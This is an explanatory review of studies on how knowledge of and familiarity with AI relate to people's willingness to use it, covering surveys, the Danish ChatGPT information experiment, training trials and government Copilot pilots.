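*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. If unfamiliarity causes distrust, they should have been less willing. Most people expect them to be. In each of four groups surveyed, including business students and LinkedIn users, between 64% and 74% predicted that people with more knowledge of AI would want to use it more. When 36 executives at a large European insurance company were asked which customers they would target with new AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

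### Testing knowledge instead of asking about it

Tully and colleagues measured AI literacy with multiple-choice tests. They wrote one test of 25 questions, covering where companies use algorithms, how AI works and what the law requires. For a second test, they gave Claude and ChatGPT a published list of 17 AI skills, asked both for a question on each skill, and picked the better of the two. They then compared the scores with how inclined people are to use AI, which they call receptivity. One of their seven studies compared countries, and the other six compared individuals.

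| Participants | What the researchers measured | Change for each extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use AI for written assignments (1 to 5) | −0.05 |
| 401 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months (1 to 5) | −0.09 |
| 1,006 US adults, matched to the population | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks (1 to 7) | −0.10 |
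| 1,000 people on Prolific | Readiness for AI products in general (1 to 7) | −0.04 |
| 1,099 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks (1 to 7) | −0.05 |
| 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks (1 to 7) | −0.12 or +0.08, depending on the tasks |

These differences are small. In the sample matched to the US population, someone with 18 correct answers out of 25 would score about half a point lower on the seven-point scale than someone with 13. The published statistics imply that knowledge explained about 10% of the variation between people in that study, and only about 0.5% in the study of general readiness. The second figure is more relevant here because, of the six sets of questions, only the readiness set covered trust. One of its questions was whether people trust companies that use AI as much as they trust other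 companies.

Receptivity differs from trust in other ways too. The undergraduates rated how much of an assignment they would leave to a chatbot, on a scale that went up to submitting its text unchanged. A student who refused may have been thinking about cheating rather than the quality of the text. In the studies that compared AI with a human, low scorers leaned more towards AI than high scorers did, but both groups may still have preferred the human. Apart from past use, the researchers measured only opinions and imagined choices, so no participant had to rely on AI when an error would have had consequences for them.

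### Why AI can appeal to people who think less of it

Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to AI seeming magical to people who don't know how it works. Suppose someone who knows little about AI hears that it can predict how funny a joke will be. She may assume that it has a sense of humour. She can't explain how a machine could have one, so she feels awe, and this makes her want to use AI. Someone who knows that AI finds patterns in large numbers of rated jokes is less impressed.

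The researchers tested this by asking people how much they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". People who scored lower on AI knowledge agreed more. Based on the researchers' estimates, seeing AI as magical accounted for roughly 10% to 30% of the link between knowledge and preference for AI in the sample matched to the US population.

In the Prolific study, people who knew less about AI rated it as less capable and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. The capability ratings covered whether an algorithm could do seven things, including writing a news article, driving a car and playing the piano. In a follow-up to another study, people who knew less also considered the use of AI less ethical. When Tully and colleagues controlled for fear and perceived capability, the link between low knowledge and readiness for AI became stronger.

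These results are partly consistent with the claim that unfamiliarity causes distrust. People who knew less about AI had more doubts about what it can do, although the seven tasks were very different from most office work. These doubts do not necessarily make people less willing to use AI.

The last study gives a reason to expect a different result for much clerical work. Tully and colleagues had Claude write ten pairs of tasks, each pair from the same field. One task in each pair seemed to need distinctly human qualities, such as writing an opinion article for a news outlet, and the other did not, such as checking the outlet's sources. Half of the participants rated the first kind and half the second. People who knew less about AI were more willing to let it do the tasks that seemed to need human qualities, while people who knew more were more willing to let it do the other tasks.

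Comparing timesheets with the payroll is closer to checking sources than to writing an opinion article. If the result carries over to real work, a payroll administrator who knew more about AI would be keener to use it to check timesheets, but less keen to let it write to a bereaved colleague. That would be a sensible way to divide the work if AI is better at checking timesheets.

Tully and colleagues measured people's knowledge of AI but did not teach anyone about it, so they can't show that learning about AI changes people's minds. For example, people who already dislike AI may read more about it.

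### Chatbots may be an exception

Of the six studies, only the one on past use recorded what people said they had done. It covered image generators, productivity tools, design services, health apps and writing assistants such as ChatGPT. Tully and colleagues averaged the five answers. Inouzhe Valdes reanalysed the same data in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) and separated writing assistants from the other four.

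People who knew less about AI were still more likely to have used it, but this pattern came mainly from tools other than writing assistants. Adjusted for age, income and some other differences, the probability that someone had never used a given one of these tools rose from 50% for people with about eight correct answers out of 17 to 82% for people with all 17. For writing assistants it rose only from 27% to 35%, a difference that could be due to chance. So the evidence that knowing less about AI encourages people to use it is weakest for writing assistants, the tool that most non-technical workers are likely to be offered.

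The result for writing assistants, however, depends on the method. When Inouzhe Valdes used the original study's adjustments, people who knew less about AI did use writing assistants more often, though they were not clearly more likely to have tried one. Those adjustments include one for how keen people are on new technology in general. People who know more about AI tend to be keener on technology, and keen people use more AI, so without this adjustment, some of the reluctance that goes with knowledge may not show up in the results.

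Careless answers could have produced part of the pattern for the other tools. Depending on the tool, 65% to 78% of participants had never used it. Someone who stopped reading and clicked at random would get a low test score and would also probably report using several of these tools. Four people failed an attention check at the start of the survey, but others could have lost interest after it. Random answers would distort the figures for writing assistants less, because genuine answers about them already covered the whole scale.

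### Differences between countries

Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries. They measured knowledge with an index of AI talent from the news company Tortoise Media, and attitudes with an Ipsos poll from late 2021. In the poll, 19,504 adults said whether they agreed with statements about AI, including the one about trusting companies that use it. Agreement was on average about six percentage points lower in a country with twice the talent score of another, or about four points lower after the researchers adjusted for life expectancy, education and income. The trust statement alone showed the same pattern.

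This is weak evidence about how unfamiliarity with AI affects a person's trust in it. The index counts AI job titles, programming activity and online courses, so a country could score highly because it has many AI engineers, even if most people there know very little about AI. The poll also took place a year before ChatGPT's release. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on a more recent survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, but national averages cannot show whether the people in each country who know least are the ones who trust AI most.

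### Users know little more than non-users

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults about how chatbots work. About 30% used chatbots at least sometimes and 42% had never used one. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post by the education researcher Punya Mishra, analyses the full data.

Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, while 4% thought chatbots were mainly for managing spreadsheets. This fits the claim that people picture AI as a writing tool, but the correct answer mentioned both writing and answering questions, so the result can't show which one people had in mind.

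Fewer people knew how a chatbot answers a question. 28% correctly said that it guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it has learned. The most common answer, at 45%, was that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Regular users did no better, with 27% correct and 44% choosing the database. They did better than adults overall on how AI learns to write. Among all adults, 39% knew that it learns from huge amounts of text.

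The database answer has some basis, since many chatbots can now search the web, but they still compose the reply themselves and can get it wrong. Mishra argues that people who imagine a database are likely to trust chatbots too much. This is plausible, since a payroll administrator who thought a chatbot copied tax thresholds from an official table would have little reason to check them. But Mishra did not compare people's answers with how much they trusted AI.

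Only 51% of adults knew that "hallucination" means AI makes things up. The figure was 52% for non-users and 49% for users, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some of those who got it wrong may have known that chatbots invent facts but not what the word meant.

A larger and more recent survey suggests that using AI increases people's confidence in their understanding of it more than their actual knowledge. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 5,154 US adults judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate in July 2026. They got 48% right on average, about the same as random guessing, and daily users got 49%. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults.

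Rutgers found that people who used AI every day were almost as likely to be worried about it as adults overall (48% compared with half). Although 27% of adults used AI every day, fewer than one in ten would let it make an unsupervised decision about hiring, loans or parole.

### Why non-users have a lower opinion of AI

Surveys that compare users with non-users seem to contradict Tully and colleagues. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues surveyed 960 US adults through Prolific in August 2025 for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026). Most non-users had a negative opinion of generative AI's capabilities and impact, while users were overwhelmingly positive about both.

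But non-users made up only 6.5% of the sample, or about 62 people. They were also unusual non-users, since they had chosen to answer a survey advertised as being about attitudes to generative AI. And the question about capabilities was ambiguous. It asked whether people had a positive or negative opinion of AI's capabilities, so someone who thought AI was far too good at making fake videos could answer "very negative".

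Some non-users seem to object to AI for reasons that a demonstration would not address. Li and colleagues found that non-users were more likely than users to mention how developers collect and use data. One called generative AI a product of theft and plagiarism. Users mostly mentioned faults they could see for themselves, such as invented facts or wordy answers. Some non-users may therefore know more about developers' data practices than the average user does. Similarly, *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) reports that people with a better understanding of AI ethics found uses of AI less acceptable. General AI skills had no clear link with acceptance of personal uses.

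Some users in the survey by Li and colleagues had a good sense of when to rely on AI. One who was familiar with AI had asked a chatbot for recipes but would not do so when cooking for a friend with a nut allergy, because a mistake could be fatal. Another user, also familiar with AI, showed no such caution and called it unbiased and based on facts.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed a better sample in June and July 2026, with 1,320 US adults, including 253 who had not used AI in the past month. The table shows the share of each group who expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years. Light users had used AI up to "a few times" in the past month.

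| Negative effect expected on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Non-users were more pessimistic overall, but no more worried than heavy users about jobs or privacy. Their pessimism may come more from expecting fewer benefits. In the center's previous survey, in February and March, 72% of heavy users but only 31% of non-users expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research. In the summer survey, 47% of non-users had heard little or nothing about AI, compared with 9% of heavy users.

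The results so far support the idea that unfamiliarity leads to distrust, but the results by age do not. Among adults under 30, 15% had not used AI in the past month, compared with 34% of those aged 65 and over. Yet 47% of the younger group expected AI to harm the country, compared with 30% of the older group. Younger people may have more to lose from changes in the job market or hear different things about AI.

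### Whether use or opinion comes first

These results conflict less than they seem to, because being "familiar with AI" can mean having heard a lot about it, using it often or knowing how it works. The Searchlight and Rutgers surveys suggest that use and knowledge are only weakly related, so users can think better of AI than non-users even if the people who understand it best are slightly more reluctant to use it. Willingness to use AI is also distinct from belief in its capability. In the Prolific study, low scorers rated AI as less capable but were slightly more willing to use it.

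The experience of using AI may also explain little of the difference between users and non-users. Suppose that half of 100 office workers think a chatbot would help them and half think it wouldn't. Forty of the first group try one, and so do ten of the second, perhaps because their manager asks them to. If nobody changes their mind, a pollster would find that 80% of users and only 20% of non-users think chatbots are helpful. Workers who try a chatbot, find it useless and give up widen the difference further, because surveys that ask about recent use count them as non-users.

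Surveys that interview the same people more than once can help separate cause from effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, so it could check whether those who started using AI in between became more positive or had already been more positive. However, its topline report gives no separate results for them. The comparison would still leave some doubt, because a new job could change both how much a person uses AI and what they think of it. In the North Carolina pilot, which followed the same employees, perceived usefulness fell after eight weeks with Copilot, so using AI does not always improve opinions of it.

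A payroll administrator might need different kinds of familiarity with AI for different decisions. Watching a chatbot match timesheets with the payroll could show her that it can do that job. A lesson on how chatbots generate text would be more useful when she has to decide whether to check a tax threshold it has given her, and it might make her trust the answer less.

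## The Danish experiment that told workers what ChatGPT can do

About a year after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard told Danish workers what it can do. This changed the workers' expectations of ChatGPT but had no detectable effect on their use of it (*The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, 2025). They also found that people who had never used ChatGPT expected almost as much of it as people who had. Both findings are evidence against the idea that non-users stay away from AI because they underestimate it.

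Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, invited about 100,000 workers to answer a questionnaire between November 2023 and January 2024, and about 18,000 completed it. The workers came from 11 occupations in which ChatGPT could speed up at least one task. Two of these, software development and IT support, are technical. The other nine were office clerks, accountants, customer support staff, financial advisers, human resources staff, journalists, legal professionals, marketing professionals and teachers.

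The researchers linked the answers to official registers of people's jobs, pay and age. The registers showed that those who answered were on average three years older than those invited, but earned about the same. Everyone who finished the questionnaire entered a lottery, and the researchers varied the size of the prize at random. More people took part when the prize was bigger, but the answers did not noticeably change, which suggests that people who ignored the survey held similar views.

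Almost all of these workers had heard of ChatGPT. About 41% had used it for work, ranging from 65% of marketing professionals to 12% of financial advisers.

### How experts rated the tasks

Before telling workers what ChatGPT could do, the researchers rated how much time it could save on each task. They imagined a worker with average experience who had ChatGPT, the internet and the usual software. If ChatGPT could halve the time the task took, and a reviewer could not tell whether the worker had used it, they rated the time saving as "large". Otherwise they rated it as "small or no", so a task that took 40% less time with ChatGPT would get the lower rating.

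Humlum and Vestergaard had a GPT model rate thousands of job duties from a US government database in this way, and compared its ratings with their own for 100 randomly chosen tasks. For each occupation, they then picked six tasks that matched the job's average rating. An office clerk's six included answering the telephone, sorting the post, and computing, recording and proofreading data. The researchers rated all 66 tasks independently, agreed with the model every time, and checked the results with industry specialists and technology experts in Denmark.

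These ratings are informed opinions, because nobody timed workers doing the tasks. They also describe GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time.

### What people who had never used ChatGPT expected

Workers rated the six tasks for their occupation by the same rule, first for an average colleague and later for themselves. They also said whether they intended to use ChatGPT for each task in the next two weeks.

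| | Had used ChatGPT | Had never used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which they expected it to halve their own time | 32.6% | 30.6% |
| Intended to use it, among those tasks | 36.3% | 3.3% |
| Intended to use it, among all other tasks | 8.3% | 0.5% |

This is strong evidence against the idea that low expectations keep people from using AI. The figures imply that people who had never used ChatGPT intended to use it for about 1.4% of their tasks, compared with about 17% for people who had used it. If the non-users had expected as much from ChatGPT as users did but had remained just as reluctant, their 1.4% would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even if they had expected ChatGPT to halve the time for every task, it would have risen only to 3.3%.

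The averages were similar, but people who had never used ChatGPT were uncertain about 64% of their ratings, compared with 45% for people who had. Many may have guessed. The two groups could also have had different tasks in mind, so the averages cannot show which group judged ChatGPT more accurately.

The questionnaire also suggested uses that some workers might never have thought of. When asked whether ChatGPT could help her proofread data, a payroll administrator might say that it probably could, even if the idea had never occurred to her. The survey therefore measured what people believed once a task had been suggested to them, and their everyday picture of ChatGPT may have been much narrower.

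With that reservation, the answers are evidence against the claim that non-users see AI mainly as a copywriting tool. Financial advisers expected ChatGPT to halve their time on 43% of their tasks, the highest figure for any occupation, although few had used it for work. None of the six tasks they were asked about was copywriting; they included analysing clients' finances and keeping investment plans up to date. Journalists expected it to halve their time on only 21% of their tasks, although these included non-writing tasks such as arranging interviews and presenting news programmes.

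### Why workers did not plan to use it

Some workers expected ChatGPT to halve their time on an upcoming task but still did not intend to use it. When the researchers asked why, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 9% were afraid of losing their job to ChatGPT or of becoming dependent on it. Workers could give more than one reason, and the reasons varied widely between occupations.

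| | Financial advisers | Teachers | Journalists | Office clerks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks they did not intend to use ChatGPT for, among those it could halve | 82% | 61% | 48% | 62% |
| Reason: need training | 33% | 66% | 61% | 45% |
| Reason: employer restricts use | 61% | 5% | 15% | 26% |
| Reason: data confidentiality | 20% | 18% | 21% | 26% |
| Reason: would enjoy the work less | 7% | 24% | 24% | 8% |
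| Reason: fear of being replaced | 7% | 5% | 15% | 7% |

Employers' rules were the main obstacle to using ChatGPT for financial advisers, who handle sensitive client information. A training course would not help an adviser whose bank bans it. Teachers faced few such rules but often felt they lacked the skills to use ChatGPT. About a quarter of teachers and journalists said it would make their work less enjoyable, which is a good reason to avoid it even if it saves time.

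The list of reasons did not include distrust of ChatGPT's accuracy. Workers who expected many mistakes had probably already said that ChatGPT could not halve their time at the same quality, so the researchers would not have asked them this question. The 42% and 36% therefore describe people who already thought well of ChatGPT for the task. They do not measure distrust among Danish workers in general, though many US non-users in Pew's 2026 survey gave distrust as a major reason.

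### The difference between men and women

Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. The gap was still 14 points after the researchers accounted for age, experience, earnings and wealth, and 12 points when they compared colleagues in the same workplace who did similar tasks.

Women expected ChatGPT to halve their time on 32.7% of their tasks and men on 31.7%, so low expectations cannot explain this 12-point gap. Women were less sure of their ratings, but accounting for this reduced the gap by only about 1.4 points. Among workers who expected large time savings but did not plan to use ChatGPT, 45% of women said they needed training, a higher share than among men. Men more often mentioned employers' rules and confidential data.

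Women may also take bans more seriously than men. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a survey experiment with 514 Norwegian students in which women responded more strongly to a ban on ChatGPT. The women were also worse than the men at writing instructions for it, so some of the women who asked for training may have had good reason to.

### How the information experiment worked

Comparing users with never-users could not show whether beliefs affect use, so the researchers included an experiment in the questionnaire. They randomly divided about 12,000 of the 18,000 workers into two groups of about the same size.

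After workers rated the six tasks for an average colleague, one group saw the expert ratings next to their own, with an explanation of one or two sentences for each. The other group saw only a summary of their own answers. Everyone then said how much time ChatGPT could save them personally and whether they intended to use it. Two weeks later, the researchers asked everyone about their beliefs again, and also asked whether they had used ChatGPT for these tasks. About 4,000 people from the two groups completed this second questionnaire.

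The information could raise or lower a worker's expectations, depending on where they started. The researchers therefore estimated an equation of this form:

outcome = a + b × gap + c × told + d × told × gap

The gap is the share of tasks on which the worker expected large time savings minus the share on which the experts did. If a worker doubted that ChatGPT could halve the time for three tasks where the experts thought it could, and agreed with them on the other three, her gap would be −0.5. "Told" is 1 for workers who saw the expert ratings and 0 for the others. The number d measures how strongly seeing the ratings corrected workers' initial estimates that were too low or too high. If d is negative, workers who started too low moved up relative to those who started too high.

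| Outcome | Estimate of d | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about own time savings, straight afterwards | −0.149 | 0.012 |
| Intention to use ChatGPT | −0.014 | 0.013 |
| Belief about own time savings, two weeks later | −0.087 | 0.024 |
| Actual use during the two weeks | 0.015 | 0.019 |

The ratings clearly changed what workers believed, and in the smaller group who answered twice, more than half of the change lasted two weeks. The estimated effects on intention and use could both be due to chance, and the one on use is in the opposite direction from the one expected.

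Women's beliefs at first responded more than twice as strongly to the information as men's. Women who had underestimated ChatGPT also became slightly more likely to say they would use it, but there was no sign that they went on to do so. An earlier version of the study, *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024), reported that the information had changed intentions to use ChatGPT among workers in general. The published article describes that effect as muted.

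### Other explanations for the result

Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that the workers' beliefs changed, but that obstacles such as employers' rules and a lack of training kept workers from acting on their new beliefs. Workers who were persuaded by the ratings but still did not intend to use ChatGPT mostly gave these two reasons. But several other explanations are possible, and more than one could be true.

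One is that the ratings changed people's beliefs too little. For a worker with a gap of −0.5, the estimates imply that seeing the ratings raised the share of tasks she expected ChatGPT to do in half the time by about five percentage points, or about a third of a task out of six. A change that small might not affect how anyone works.

The experiment can rule out a large effect of beliefs on use, but not a small one. Among workers who had not seen the ratings, those who expected ChatGPT to halve the time for one more task used it for only about 0.2 more tasks on average. An effect of that size would have put d for use at about −0.017, which is within the range consistent with the data, about −0.02 to 0.05. If workers had used ChatGPT for every extra task they came to believe it could halve the time for, d would have been near −0.087, which is outside that range.

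Two weeks is also a short time, so the experiment cannot show whether the information had an effect later. An accountant who learned in November that ChatGPT can help with a tax return might not have one to prepare until spring. Someone whose employer restricts ChatGPT might need months to get permission.

The reasons people gave may also have been excuses. Saying "I need training" is easier than admitting you aren't interested, and using ChatGPT takes no special technical skill. The researchers suggest that some of these workers were reluctant to try it. Half of those who had never used ChatGPT said they needed training, a larger share than among those who had. But 13% of workers who had used it and expected it to halve their time on a task still said they needed training first. Since they had already tried it, they may have wanted help fitting it into their jobs.

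ChatGPT was also much weaker then, so a payroll administrator who believed the ratings and tried the free version might soon have given up. A similar experiment with today's agents might have a larger effect, especially if workers watched an agent do their own work instead of reading two sentences about what it can do.

Workers may also have expected too much of ChatGPT. Halving the time for 32% of tasks would save 16% of working hours if all tasks took equally long. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), chatbot users in the same occupations reported saving an average of 2.8% of their hours in late 2024. The average is low partly because they used chatbots only every third or fourth day, but even on those days they saved 6% to 7%. People who ignored the experts' advice may have lost less time than the ratings implied.

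Workers also don't always have much to gain from saving time. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks. It found no detectable effect of chatbot use on earnings two years after ChatGPT's release, and ruled out an average effect of more than 2%. An office clerk who believes every expert rating could still see little point in learning to use a tool that would bring her more work for the same pay.

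### What happened when employers encouraged AI

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed the same occupations again in November and December 2024, with about 25,000 workers from 7,000 workplaces. Bans had become rare, with 6% of workers saying their employer prohibited chatbots. About 43% said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, and 21% said their employer allowed it.

Workers were more likely to have used a chatbot at work if their employer encouraged it, offered training or provided its own chatbot. Where employers did none of these, 41% of workers had used one. The share was 57% where the employer only provided a chatbot, 69% where it only offered training, 76% where it only encouraged use and 93% where it did all three. Daily use was 7% where employers did none of these and 28% where they did all three.

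Encouragement takes very little effort, so its strong link with use is surprising. It may work by removing doubt about what the rules allow. A payroll administrator who is unsure whether she may paste an employee's question into a chatbot is sensible to hold back, and a clear statement from her manager could quickly remove that doubt.

But employers did not choose their policies at random. As with Gallup's figures on managers' support, workers may have used AI before their employers encouraged it, and people who use AI may be more likely to notice encouragement. The pattern remained when the researchers used colleagues' reports of the employer's policy, and when they accounted for the firm's age, size and productivity and for differences in workers' tasks. These checks don't establish whether use or encouragement came first, and the researchers call their comparison descriptive.

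Humlum and Vestergaard also found a smaller gap between men's and women's use of chatbots where employers encouraged it. The gap was about 12 percentage points without encouragement and 5 points with it. It was 3.6 points in workplaces that provided training, which fits the first survey, where women asked for training more often. However, the gap in frequent use may have been wider where employers encouraged chatbots without providing training.

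Workers whose employers trained them but did not encourage use reported smaller gains from chatbots. The researchers think these courses may have been meant to prevent misuse. A two-hour session on what staff must never paste into ChatGPT counts as training in a survey, but it may leave a nervous employee even less willing to use ChatGPT.

A trial of Microsoft Copilot also suggests that the workplace matters. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) randomised which workers got access, so keen employees could not choose to have it. In the firm with the lowest use, workers with access used Copilot in only 6.3% of weeks, compared with 75% in the firm with the highest. Access alone did not produce regular use. But the firms differed in many ways, so the result cannot show whether encouragement, training or the type of work caused the gap.

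### Trials that randomised training

If a lack of training keeps people from using AI, training a random half of them should increase that half's use. Chen and Bao (2026) tested this in *Training for Technology* with 164 law students, who took an exam on spotting the legal issues in a case. Some had no access to AI, some could choose to use a language model, and some had the same choice after about ten minutes of training.

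Among students with access to the model, 41% of those who received training used it, compared with 26% of those who did not. The trained group also scored 0.27 grade points higher than the untrained group, or about a third of a letter grade. Access without training did not improve results. The estimates suggest training helped mainly by persuading more students to use the model rather than by making existing users better at it, although the study was too small to be sure.

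This result supports the Danish workers who said they needed training, and shows that even a very short session can matter. But if the groups were of similar size, the difference in use is only about eight students. Part of the effect may also have come from encouragement, since a lesson from the people running the exam could have reassured students that using AI was acceptable. Unlike many workers, students also have no clients who would suffer from a mistake.

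The Stockholm School of Economics ran a longer trial with employees of the Swedish truck maker Scania in late 2024 and early 2025. One group had no access to ChatGPT through the trial, another had access, and a third had access and structured training. The school's *GenAI at work*, an account of preliminary results presented in March 2026, reports that 5% of employees with access alone did not use the tool, compared with 1% of those with training. Very frequent users made up 7% of those with access alone and 12% of those with training.

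One director who had access but no training said "I don't know where to start" and went back to ordinary work. Krakowski, one of the researchers, thinks the training worked more because it gave people a starting point than because it gave them tips on writing prompts. That explanation fits the idea that people need to connect a general tool with a particular task.

However, only half of those offered training attended, and it's unclear from the school's account whether the 1% covers everyone offered it or only those who went. If it covers only those who went, some of the difference may be due to keener employees choosing to attend. The trial also included few non-users, since more than 80% of participants used the tools regularly, so it is better evidence about turning occasional users into frequent ones than about reaching people who refuse to start.

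Newer trials may fill this gap. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026), registered in May 2026, is designed to test nudges and training, and will look separately at employees who have access to AI but have not made it part of their work. *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (2026) will examine whether targeted training improves performance at a global bank, in a job that depends on relationships. It is due to run until June 2027.

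## Government trials of Copilot before and after use

The Danish workers read a sentence or two about each task ChatGPT could help with. In North Carolina, Australia and Britain, government staff used Microsoft 365 Copilot in their own jobs for weeks or months. The North Carolina Department of Transportation and the Australian Treasury surveyed the same people before and after their trials, and in both places staff found Copilot less useful than they had expected.

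### Eight weeks in North Carolina

The North Carolina Department of Transportation has about 11,000 employees, and 175 of them took part in its 2025 Copilot pilot. They answered a questionnaire, took a course of one to two hours and then got Copilot in Word, Outlook, Teams, Excel and PowerPoint, with further training every week. In the eighth week, 133 answered a second questionnaire. Shoghli and colleagues excluded nine who had given the same answer to every question in at least one questionnaire, leaving 124.

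Most of these people (81%) had little or no earlier experience with Copilot, and about half had little or no experience with ChatGPT.

| Average score (1 to 5) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 3.85 | 3.62 |
| Perceived ease of use | 3.60 | 3.69 |
| Intention to use | 3.80 | 3.88 |
| Trust | 3.20 | 3.24 |

Only the fall in usefulness ratings was statistically significant. It was modest, and on average staff still leaned towards agreeing that Copilot helped them. They also intended to use Copilot as much as before, although the expectation-confirmation model predicts that disappointed users become less keen to continue.

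Trust may have stayed level partly because staff had little chance to find out whether they could rely on Copilot. Two of the four statements about trust were about depending on Copilot at critical moments and letting it handle sensitive data. The pilot's rules told staff to check Copilot's output before using it and to keep confidential and personal information out of the tool, so a payroll administrator, for example, could not have asked it to look at anyone's pay.

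### Sceptics and enthusiasts

To see whether the averages hid larger changes, Shoghli and colleagues sorted staff into groups by their four scores on the first questionnaire. They used k-means, a standard method in which a computer places three points among the scores and assigns each person to the nearest one. It then moves each point to the average of the people assigned to it and reassigns everyone, repeating both steps until the groups stop changing. Two groups did best on two statistical checks, but one would have contained nearly everyone, so the researchers chose three.

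After the pilot, the computer assigned each person's new scores to the nearest of the three original points.

| Group before the pilot | Sceptics after | Cautiously positive after | Enthusiasts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 sceptics | 21 | 14 | 0 |
| 70 cautiously positive | 8 | 53 | 9 |
| 19 enthusiasts | 2 | 11 | 6 |

40% of the sceptics became more positive, and 68% of the enthusiasts became less positive. In all, 23 people became more positive and 21 became less positive, so the averages changed little.

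"Sceptic" is a strong word for the first group. Their average score for usefulness was initially 3.05, almost exactly neutral, so few of them can have been convinced that Copilot was useless. The average was 3.05 again after eight weeks, because the 14 who moved up raised their scores by an average of 0.41 points, while the 21 who stayed lowered theirs by an average of 0.27. The sceptics found Copilot easier to use than they had expected (3.54, up from 3.18), and their trust rose from 2.61 to 2.84.

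The enthusiasts' scores fell on all four measures. Usefulness went from 4.75 to 3.95 and trust from 4.22 to 3.53, though they still thought better of Copilot than the other groups did.

### Movement that would have happened without Copilot

Some of these changes probably reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to become milder when a survey is repeated. Suppose an employee usually rates Copilot 4.2 out of 5, but her score varies between 3.7 and 4.7 depending on her mood and how she reads the questions. If researchers call everyone above 4.5 an enthusiast, they will include her only if she scores higher than usual that day. She will probably score lower on the next survey, even if she has never used Copilot.

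Sorting people into three groups makes the effect look more dramatic. Enthusiasts can only stay or move down, sceptics can only stay or move up, and changing one or two answers can move someone near a border into another group. The groups changed little in size, with sceptics going from 35 to 31 and enthusiasts from 19 to 15. This is roughly what we would expect if scores merely fluctuated, because new people would replace those who left each group.

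Regression to the mean does not easily explain why usefulness scores fell across all 124 people, since the researchers had not picked them for their high scores. It should also pull both extreme groups towards the average by about the same proportion. The sceptics began 0.80 points below the average usefulness score and ended 0.57 below it, so about 70% of the gap remained. The enthusiasts began 0.90 points above the average and ended 0.33 above it, so less than 40% of their gap remained. Some of the enthusiasts' disappointment was therefore probably real, although 19 people are too few to be sure. The sceptics' smaller change could be regression alone. The pilot had no comparison group that answered both questionnaires without getting Copilot, so there is no measure of how much scores would have changed without it.

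### Which uses lasted

Before the pilot, staff ticked the tasks they expected to use Copilot for, and afterwards they ticked the ones they had used it for. Shoghli and colleagues report the answers separately for the 21 people who moved to a less positive group and the other 103. Combined, they look like this:

| Task | Expected to use Copilot | Had used Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 89% | 92% |
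| Communication | 83% | 82% |
| Finding information | 69% | 65% |
| Brainstorming | 56% | 47% |
| Data and charts | 73% | 43% |
| Presentations | 62% | 34% |

Part of the drop probably reflects disappointment, since staff complained about Copilot's performance in Excel and recurring errors in some Office programs. Some people may also have had no presentation to make in those eight weeks.

Nearly three-quarters of these employees expected to use Copilot for data and charts, although most had hardly used it before. After eight weeks, they were using it mostly for writing and summarising. People can therefore get a narrow picture of generative AI from trying it as well as from never having tried it.

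The share of participants worried about accuracy fell from 74% to 44%, the share worried about privacy and data fell from 56% to 23%, and the share with no concerns rose from 18% to 39%. Training and the ban on sensitive data may explain much of the fall in concern, so it is not clear that experience alone reassured them.

Concern about jobs and skills rose instead, from 18% to 44%. It rose most among the 21 people who had become less positive, from one person to ten. This category covers more than fear of being replaced, as it includes relying too much on AI and losing the habit of thinking critically. An Australian public servant quoted in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* had a similar worry, that Copilot could leave staff without deep knowledge of their subjects. People may develop such worries only after using the tool, for example when they notice that they skip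 the reports it summarises.

### Higher hopes at the Australian Treasury

In May 2024, the Australian Treasury began a 14-week trial of Copilot with 218 staff, all of whom had applied to take part. Its *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) compares the answers of 100 people who completed surveys before and after the trial.

| Share of staff who said | Before (expected) | After (experienced) |
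|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter of their workload could be, or had been, done more effectively | 94% | 41% |
| Copilot made them faster | 85% | 49% |
| Copilot cut time on low-value tasks | 92% | 61% |
| Copilot improved the quality of their work | 46% | 39% |
| They felt positive about using Copilot at the Treasury | 83% | 58% |
| They felt negative about it | 0% | 21% |

The change in the first row is the largest but the hardest to interpret, because the question changed. The first survey asked how much work "automation" could help with, and the second asked how much Copilot had helped with. An economist could answer 40% the first time and 10% the second without changing her view of automation. The question about feelings was the same both times, so the answers to it are better evidence of disappointment.

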